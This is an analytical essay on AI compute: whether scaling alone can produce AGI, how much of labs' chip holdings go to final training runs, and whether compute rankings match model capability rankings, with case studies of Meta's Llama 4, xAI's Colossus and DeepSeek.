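More chips don't solve this directly, because a larger model's weights are just as fixed after training as a smaller one's. They can make a workaround possible, such as having the model re-read all its old notes before each job. Suppose an assistant with 70 billion parameters collects 100,000 tokens of notes on each of 250 working days. By the end of the year, each re-reading would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or half an hour on an H100 at peak speed. The actual amount of computation would be higher, because the model also has to relate the tokens to one another. Re-reading is also a poor substitute for some kinds of learning, such as learning to play the violin.

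The predictions on the other side are harder to judge because most of them are not yet due. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, which means by January 2028. AI's successes in 2026 were impressive, but they are not clear evidence for compute alone because developers also changed their training methods and the memory software around their models.

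Sceptics have generally been better at identifying ways of learning that language models lack than at predicting which tasks the models would never manage. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more to see whether the models improve on long, truly unfamiliar problems as well as on benchmarks. If such a model still couldn't learn a new job from experience, there would be a much stronger case that AGI requires a method these models lack.

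### Big computers and new ideas

Many researchers now take a middle position. They think AGI will require both a great deal of compute and new methods, and that compute will help find those methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling". He told an interviewer that the field was returning to "the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Transformer.

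Sam Altman has also said that he expects someone to find a new architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus takes this as an admission that scaling won't be enough. The remark he quotes doesn't go that far, because Altman could expect a better architecture and still think the present one could reach AGI more slowly or at greater cost.

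Computing power helps researchers find good ideas because they usually can't tell whether an idea works without trying it. If researchers had 1,000 ideas, two of them good, and each test took 1,000 chips for a day, a laboratory with 10,000 chips could try them all in 100 days, while one with 1,000 chips would need almost three years. If neither good idea were on the list, the larger laboratory would only find out sooner that none of the ideas worked.

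AI systems might eventually supply the ideas too. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism, which holds that current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own successors. METR's results give this view some support, since the models METR tested were poor at designing useful new experiments. If models remain poor at this, human researchers will have to find the missing method, however many chips they have.

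AGI may not be far off even if it requires new methods. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer was invented, and argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up. If someone invented a better method in 2030, a frontier laboratory could apply enormous computing power to it almost immediately. This is a good argument as long as the new method suits existing chips. The Transformer did, because it can process many tokens in parallel during training. A method that had to learn from one experience after another, as a child does, might use the same hardware much less efficiently.

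### Does bought performance count?

Learner drivers under 18 in Florida must log 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Suppose an AI system could learn to drive just as well, but only after 5 million hours in a simulator. People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the system was a step toward AGI.

OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention how a system learned or what it cost to train, so inefficient learning wouldn't disqualify a system as AGI. The expense might not matter commercially either. A company could copy a finished driving system into a million cars, so that five million hours of training would come to five hours a car. If scaling could produce such systems for most kinds of work, it would produce AGI in the Charter's sense.

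*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AGI might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), notes that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. A large organisation of copies might still achieve far more than a single model could. This would help a firm meet an economic definition of AGI, but it wouldn't improve one system's result on a test of how quickly it learns.

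The driving system does much worse under François Chollet's definition. His formula divides by experience, so with the same skill, difficulty and prior knowledge, the system would score one hundred-thousandth as much as the human learner. More training data could lower its score even while making it a better driver. Using more compute doesn't directly lower the score, though. If extra chips let a system do more computation on the same 50 hours of practice and learn more from them, its score would rise.

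*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) is stricter. It defines intelligence as adaptability, which includes how much energy and data a system needs to adapt. An AGI would have to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, who can choose, plan and carry out useful experiments. If a firm's system matched people but used a thousand times as much electricity, it would count as less intelligent than they are. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* applies a similar idea to the first ARC-AGI test and finds that frontier models came close to human scores but used about 20 to 40 times as much effort.

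Legg and Hutter's formula goes to the other extreme and charges nothing for computation.

Under the common definition, whether more computing power alone could produce AGI depends on whether learning counts as one of the tasks. If a system only has to do existing work as well as people do, enough compute might produce AGI by letting it practice nearly every task. That practice may not be enough if the system must also learn new kinds of work as people would.

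### How long can compute keep growing?

Even if scaling alone would eventually produce AGI, firms might not be able to keep scaling until then. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that how long scaling can continue may be the central question for scaling beyond AGI. The question also applies to the years before AGI.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's stock because it started as a small share of it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic together still had only 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

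A growing share can't exceed 100%. If two firms start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The leading laboratories' share of the industry's computing power would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. It would reach 100% after about five and a half years, but competition from other firms and other uses of AI would presumably slow its growth well before then. Once the share stopped rising, the laboratories' computing power could grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

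To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would then have to build far more. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product, and it took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Chips have historically given about 30% more computing power for the same money each year, so spending would have to roughly triple each year for new capacity to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the annual bill would reach roughly $90 trillion in 2031, not far below current gross world product. Epoch AI says more cautiously that spending would have to more than double each year, but even doubling would take the annual bill past $100 trillion in 2034.

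If spending stayed constant, progress would probably slow down, but Epoch AI doesn't predict that it would stop. Firms would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could keep looking for better methods. On Eli's figures, effective compute grows about 28-fold a year. If training compute grew 1.5-fold instead of 4.5-fold and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow about 9-fold. Methods might also improve more slowly, since researchers need chips for experiments.

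Fourfold growth could continue for longer if AI made the world economy grow much faster. One sign of very rapid commercial growth is that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. But that is small beside $1 trillion a year of investment, and according to Constantin, the AI100 study found that AI "is not yet paying its way". If scaling to AGI takes another decade of fourfold growth, systems that are not yet AGI will have to earn most of the money for it.

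## How much of a chip purchase goes into building new models?

Firms use AI chips for many things besides training new models, and a new chip can take months to start work at all. Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. If it had put every one of them into a single 90-day training run, the total would have been:

350,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

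The speed used is half the H100's 8-bit peak because developers at the time usually trained with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes half as fast. The 40% is the share of peak speed that a well-run training job might achieve. The result is about 50 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's largest model of that year, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by Meta's own figure, so the imaginary run would have been about 29 times as large. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same 40% utilization, all 350,000 could have trained it in a little over three days. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the model came out in July 2024, before Meta had received all its chips. But the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, still less than a tenth of 350,000.

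### From order to working chip

Nvidia and other chip sellers record a sale when they deliver the hardware to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI mostly counts chips as owned from that point. Somebody still has to build them into servers, ship the servers to a data centre, and connect them to power, cooling and one another. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that its machines began earning revenue about three months after delivery. By the end of that year it had cut the wait to weeks. The wait can also be much longer. In early 2025, many racks of Nvidia's new GB200 chips reportedly stood unused for months after delivery because of overheating.

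A firm also needs electricity to run its chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of the servers and networking draw about 1,450 watts, so 350,000 of them need around 500 megawatts, not counting cooling. The data centres that OpenAI used at the end of 2024 had a total capacity of about 600 megawatts.

A delay of a few months matters a great deal when firms are buying chips quickly. If a firm's stock triples every year and each chip waits the same time before it starts work, then:

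share running = 3^(−wait in years)

With a three-month wait, 76% of the chips are running, and with a six-month wait, 58% are. If the firm's stock of chips weren't growing, nearly all of them would be running in either case. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, 74% of chips were running at Meta and 69% at Google, whose stock had grown faster.

Epoch AI says it has little direct evidence about these delays, and applying an average delay to every chip can give the wrong count. Suppose a firm's stock grows from 1 million chips to 3 million in a year, and two-thirds of the new chips sit unused for a full year while the rest start work immediately. An analyst who assumed that every chip sat unused for a year would count 1 million chips in use at the end of the year, but the real number would be about 1.7 million.

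Estimates of how many chips are running worldwide also depend on the assumed installation time. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have been running by then if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

### Advertising, cloud customers and AI labs

Even the number of chips a firm owns is usually an estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its customers' orders, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among them using analysts' reports, then checks the result against each firm's capital expenditure. It estimates Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024 and 13% in 2025.

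Meta never confirmed that it had reached its 2024 target of 350,000 chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips that year. Adding the 150,000 or so that analysts thought it received in 2023 gives about 374,000, so Meta probably reached its target.

Epoch AI then estimates how many of the chips are running and how many of those a firm's AI lab uses. Its figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

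| Stage | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owned | 5.0 million | 2.3 million |
| Running | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Used by the firm's AI lab | 1.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Rented by the lab from other firms | Not estimated | 0.1 million |

Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. She didn't make clear whether she was measuring electricity, money or computing capacity. The cloud business rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, but it also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI counts that work as part of Google DeepMind's use. It guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

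50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

The 35% estimate has some basis. Google's cloud business had up to about 2 million H100-equivalents running. Epoch AI thinks Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used fewer than 1 million H100-equivalents to serve all its customers, so serving Gemini's business customers probably took less than half of the cloud business's chips. Still, Epoch AI says DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

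Meta had no cloud business in 2025, but it uses a large part of its computing power to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Like language models, these systems are now large Transformers, and Meta credits them with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent watching videos on Instagram. Since Meta's advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year, even a small improvement can pay for a lot of chips.

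In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital expenditure that year would go to its core business and not to generative AI. Most of its AI chips could still have gone to generative AI, as Epoch AI shows with an example. Suppose 49% of the spending went on generative AI, 21% on AI for recommendations, and 30% on things unrelated to AI. The core business would get the last two, which make up 51% of the money but only 30% of the AI spending. Podcast commentators put the recommendation systems' share of Meta's chips at 50–60% in the middle of 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about half of that year's new chips to the AI lab. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls the estimate "pretty rough".

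The same method puts Meta's holdings at the end of 2024, the date in Zuckerberg's video, at about 830,000 H100-equivalents, including many from Nvidia's rival AMD. About 560,000 were running, and about 250,000 were available for Meta's frontier AI work. That 250,000 is well under half of the 600,000 he had announced as infrastructure for building general intelligence, although the true number available for frontier work could be as low as 124,000 or as high as 480,000.

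Epoch AI gets these ranges by simulation (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). It gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws one value at random from each range, calculates the answer, and repeats this many times. The middle answer becomes the estimate, and 90% of the answers fall inside the range. This is why the published figures for successive stages don't multiply exactly. The simulation combines the uncertainties correctly, but it can't improve the inputs. For example, if Meta gave its lab 90% of its chips, Epoch AI's range would be wrong.

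The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading AI labs at the end of 2025. If installation took three months, 16 million were running worldwide, and the five labs had 38% of them. If it took six months, the world total would be 12 million, but the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs would also be lower, and the five labs' share would be roughly 47%. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the five labs probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology, robotics and many other uses.

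### From electricity to chips

OpenAI is easier to estimate because it has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Converting this into chips depends on the type of chip. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s, and since each GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the latter equal about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

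Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought roughly the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and gets 1.74 million. It allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure included power for cooling, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices and gets 1.64 million. Because the two methods use different evidence, their close agreement makes the estimate for OpenAI much more credible than those for Google's and Meta's labs.

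### Research, customers and final runs

An AI lab has to divide its chips between serving customers and research and development (R&D). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute, or nearly three-quarters, went to R&D.

The even split may understate research's share. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs reported leaked accounts in which OpenAI's R&D spending for 2025 included $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft, and the cost of providing its products was $7.5 billion. If all the Microsoft payments were for research compute and all the product costs were for running models, research accounted for 59% of the combined $18.1 billion. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, so the accounts are only weak evidence against an even split.

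Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, made public in October 2026, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers and at most another 7% on free users, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier that share was at least 52%, so Anthropic may have moved towards research while OpenAI moved away from it.

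R&D includes much more than training the models a firm releases. Researchers also test ideas on small and medium-sized models, generate artificial training data, and train models that turn out badly before the final training run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public.

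| Developer | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly started from the training compute of each model:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

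Denain and Wu based their estimates on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They assumed that renting a chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and that utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, was usually between 15% and 35%. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then cost about $7 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, but the cost could range from $3.6 million to $17 million. They compared each firm's spending with models released about three months later, because firms pay for most of the work before a release.

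The result for OpenAI depends heavily on how much GPT-4.5 cost to train. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 65,000 chips, 125 days and $2 an hour per chip, the run would have cost $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI's 9.6% figure implies for all final training runs. The cost would range from $130 million with every input at the bottom of its range to $1.2 billion with every input at the top.

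The total for R&D is also uncertain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over three years, the full cost was $3 billion and the share for final runs falls to 8%.

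MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generating model. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, though the figure is uncertain and probably lies between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because its research figure seems to cover only services bought from other companies, which leaves out any research on Z.ai's own machines.

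All three percentages are shares of spending, not of operations performed. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone looks for a bug, but engineers take care to keep them busy during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, none of these problems seems big enough to make final runs the main use of research compute at any of the three firms.

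### How much reaches a final run?

Nobody outside Meta knows how its AI lab divides its computing power, so the table below uses ratios from other firms as a rough illustration. The first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates for Meta at the end of 2025, and the second includes chips the lab rented. The later rows use OpenAI's even split between R&D and customers, then each of the three shares for final runs.

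| Use | H100-equivalents | Compared with chips owned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owned by Meta | 2,310,000 | 100% |
| Used by its AI lab | 996,000 | 43% |
| R&D, if half of the lab's use | 498,000 | 22% |
| Final runs, at OpenAI's 9.6% | 48,000 | 2.1% |
| Final runs, at Z.ai's 12.3% | 61,000 | 2.7% |
| Final runs, at MiniMax's 22.6% | 113,000 | 4.9% |

On these assumptions, final training runs take up the equivalent of 2–5% of the chips that Meta owns. Excluding the roughly 91,000 H100-equivalents that the lab rented lowers the range slightly, to 1.9–4.4%. Because Epoch AI is uncertain about the size of the lab, the share could be as low as about 1% or as high as about 8%.

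The borrowed ratios may not apply to Meta. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so it may need a larger share of its chips for customers than Meta's lab does. If Meta's lab put 66% of its compute into R&D, as Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic did, the range would be 2.7% to 6.4%.

These percentages are also averages over a year, and a firm doesn't train its best model all year round. A small percentage can therefore include a very large training run. An average of 3% could mean one run that used 12% of the chips for three months. For Meta, that would be nearly 280,000 H100-equivalents, many more than it used for Llama 3.1 405B.

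### Do experiments and inference count?

A firm could reply that the final run is the wrong thing to measure. A drug company spends far more on finding and testing a medicine than on making the first batch, and that earlier work is also medical progress. Likewise, OpenAI could train GPT-4.5 once because it had already used many chips to find out how. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training jobs at the same time, so it could try an idea at a serious scale before relying on it.

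This reply is right about experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that firms behind the frontier may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If those exchanges helped, some of the exploration behind MiniMax's models took place on chips Anthropic paid for, which might explain why final training runs were a larger share of MiniMax's own spending. Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, though, and three companies are too few to establish one.

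The case for counting inference is more mixed. Some inference is research, such as generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and firms normally include it in R&D already. Inference for customers helps less directly, by bringing in money. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left a lot of money for research. But Meta's advertising business, including its sales staff, also funds an AI lab. If everything that raises money for research counted as research, we couldn't usefully say how much of a chip purchase goes into new models.

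It seems fairest to count all of R&D and leave out ordinary service to customers. For Meta, that comes to about a fifth of the chips it owns, which is much more than 2–5% but still a minority.

A firm can also reassign its chips later. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Meta could in principle move chips from Instagram recommendations to training. A firm can therefore do somewhat more research with chips it now uses for other work, but it would then serve fewer customers or show people less effective advertisements.

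### Building models without buying chips

Two of the best-known frontier labs own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had access to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Meta's lab had, though it had bought far fewer chips than Meta. A firm needs access to chips to train a frontier model, but it doesn't have to buy them itself.

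The buyers are mostly big cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chips Amazon buys for a data centre in Indiana appear in Amazon's accounts, but Anthropic is their main or only user. Someone counting purchases would credit Amazon with computing power that helps to build Anthropic's Claude.

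The company using the chips can also change after the purchase. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, owns two data centres near Memphis called Colossus 1 and 2. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google, another competitor, from October.

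Epoch AI has trouble deciding which rented chips belong to which lab. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers on its own machines, and counting those machines could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI doesn't pay for them and probably can't switch them to research. It includes similar machines for Anthropic, which pays for them.

Renting chips can tie up a lab's money almost as firmly as buying them. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable even if it didn't use the capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. But the total is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic could use when it signed, because most of the chips weren't yet available to it and some of the payments run until 2036.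 The $110 billion promised to Amazon, for example, averages $11 billion a year.

Anthropic is also starting to depend less on the cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as selling it computing power. Anthropic plans to use more dedicated data centres and has agreed to lease Google-designed chips directly from Broadcom, which helps produce them, for about $161 billion. Under Epoch AI's present rules, those chips would count towards Anthropic's computing power as they came into use, whether or not anyone considered Anthropic their owner.

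## Do the firms with the most computing power have the most capable models?

An AI lab's access to chips is a better guide to what it can build than the number of chips its parent company has bought. If computing power determines which lab is ahead, the labs that use the most of it should usually have the best models.

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five American labs were using in December 2025, mostly from data on electricity, spending and chip ownership. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores the capability of each lab's models in its *LLM Leaderboard*, using a single index that is a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores below are for 4 November 2026, on version 5 of the index. SpaceXAI is xAI's name since it became part of SpaceX.

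| Lab | Compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Best model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Grok 4.7 | 35 |

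A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. With n labs, and d for the difference between a lab's two places, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

OpenAI is first by compute and third by score, so its d² is 4. Google and Anthropic are each one place out, which adds 1 apiece, and the other two labs have the same place in both orders. The total is 6, so:

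ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7

This correlation looks fairly strong, but it could easily be luck. Five labs can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would give a correlation of 0.7 or more. If compute had no effect, there would still be a 12% chance of a correlation this high.

The compute ranking is also uncertain, and only SpaceXAI's last place looks reasonably secure. If Google was ahead of OpenAI, which the intervals easily allow, the correlation rises to 0.9. If Meta was ahead of Anthropic instead, it falls to 0.5.

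The capability ranking changes much faster than anyone can build data centres. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic had the best model on an earlier version of the index, Meta was second, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI were tied for third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model was only tenth among all models. With the same compute figures, the correlation on that day was about −0.3. Two months later, Google ranked first because it had released new models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 led for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months.

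The order changed again in November. In the middle of the month, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November, according to the list of new releases in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI followed in that order, the correlation was again 0.7, even though the three leading labs had all changed places.

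The positive result comes entirely from Meta and SpaceXAI, which are low on both lists. Among the other three, OpenAI had the most compute and the lowest score on 4 November, and Anthropic had the least compute and the best model two weeks later. This may be partly because the compute figures include chips that serve customers. OpenAI would have had 870,000 H100-equivalents for research if it used about half of its chips that way, and Anthropic would have had 620,000 to 790,000 if it used 52% to 66%. That gap is smaller than the gap between their totals.

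All five labs have enormous amounts of compute. A university department with 100 chips would be near the bottom of both lists, and adding a few such departments would raise the correlation. A lab may therefore need a huge number of chips to compete, even if having the most chips doesn't give it the most capable model.

### Meta and the failure of Llama 4

In 2024, Meta's chips seemed to be helping it build leading models. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B were the best open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) when they came out. They call the release of Llama 4 the following year "disastrous". The two Llama 4 models that Meta released were smaller and had learned from a huge model called Behemoth, whose training had gone badly.

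A shortage of chips doesn't explain this. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 250,000 H100-equivalents for frontier work at the end of 2024, compared with nearly 390,000 for all of OpenAI, and Meta used only 32,000 H100s to train Behemoth. In *Meta Superintelligence*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) attribute the outcome to the model's design, its data and the way Meta ran the project. Their account is a reconstruction by outsiders, but it is unusually specific.

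Two of the design faults came from attempts to save computing power. A language model compares each token with the earlier ones, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 8,000 tokens has about 32 million pairs. If the model divides the text into four blocks of 2,000 and compares tokens only within each block, it has about 8 million. Meta used blocks like these in Behemoth. When the model processes the first token in a block, it can't use anything before it. A few parts of the model could still use the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this wasn't enough for long reasoning, which runs across many blocks. They believe Meta didn't have the tests that would have revealed the problem.

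The other fault concerned the model's "experts". Most large models now contain many of these sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Normally the model picks the best experts for each token, which can overload the popular ones and leave others undertrained. Meta at first let each expert pick its tokens instead. This spreads the work evenly and keeps the chips busy, but several experts may pick the same token and miss another. It also works better in training, where an expert might choose from 128,000 tokens at once, than in answering questions, where the model produces one token at a time. Meta switched to the normal method partway through training, and according to Patel and colleagues, the result was clearly worse than if it had used that method from the start.

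Meta also switched its training text during the run from public collections to pages it had gathered itself, and had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates. Researchers favoured competing approaches, and nobody with enough authority chose between them, so some design choices went into the model without being properly tested individually. OpenAI had similar trouble while scaling up GPT-4.5. Its researchers thought the model was getting better at unfamiliar code, then discovered that some of the supposedly private code in their test was also on the public internet. OpenAI seems to have caught the mistake in time to release a good model.

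Mark Zuckerberg concluded that Meta was short of both talent and computing power. He spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of its best researchers. That was more than the 350,000 H100s in his 2024 video would have cost. The typical offer to a researcher he wanted was $200 million over four years, enough to buy roughly 7,000 H100s at the time. Meta's chips also helped it recruit, because it promised more computing power per researcher than anyone else.

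Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, open-weight models from Chinese companies that were presumably using far fewer chips. Meta's models then improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that on one version of the index, Muse Spark scored 43 and its successors scored 51 in July and 54 in August, when the best model had 61. In early September Meta was briefly second only to Anthropic, but by November, with Muse Wonder Full, it was ten points behind Google.

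Between 2024 and 2025, Meta got many more chips but its models lost ground, so the decline must have come mainly from staff, data and methods. The recovery is much harder to explain because Meta changed several things at once. It hired new researchers, and its lab's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025. In late May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and it had begun recording employees' screens to make the tasks realistic. Kan and colleagues think this data is Meta's most underrated advantage. The timing fits the improvement over the summer, but the engineers can't have contributed to the first Muse Spark, which was already out.

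Kan and colleagues also projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though Meta would use some of it for recommendations and advertising. If that projection is right and Meta's models still rank fourth a year later, it will be hard to argue that a shortage of chips held its lab back.

### xAI and Colossus

Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023, years after its main rivals, and tried to catch up by building data centres faster than anyone else. It built so quickly that Meta copied its approach. Patel and colleagues describe how Meta began putting chips in tent-like structures without backup generators because ordinary buildings took too long. By the end of 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according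 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Buying large numbers of chips helped xAI up to a point. The two-year-old company could hardly have built Grok 4, which roughly matched GPT-5 in 2025, without them. But GPT-5 took only about a fifth as much training compute, and the comparison can't show whether OpenAI needed less because of its researchers, its training data or what it had learned from earlier models.

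In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had been using the previous December. Grok 4.6, which came out in August, still scored 61 and tied with the best model OpenAI had released by then. This suggests that chips aren't all that matters, but SpaceXAI may never have been short of chips for training, because it still had Colossus 2, which it planned to expand to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

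Grok looked much weaker by November, when Grok 4.7 was 22 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of that gap is probably due to the new version of the index, which lowers weaker models' scores more. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, scored 46 on the same version, 11 points more than Grok 4.7. Kan and colleagues describe Chinese labs as "too compute poor" to reach the frontier. If a lab that is short of chips can outscore SpaceXAI, a lack of hardware probably doesn't explain Grok's low score.

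Building quickly also gives a firm only a short lead in hardware. The record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that rate, a year after a data centre sets the record, it has less than a third of the new record-holder's compute. SpaceXAI can keep building, but Meta and the cloud companies can too.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example of a lab that did well with few chips. It took the lead in open-weight models from Meta, which Patel and colleagues call Meta's "real wake-up call". The table above omits DeepSeek because Epoch AI has not yet included Chinese labs in its estimates of compute use. The compute used to train individual models is easier to compare.

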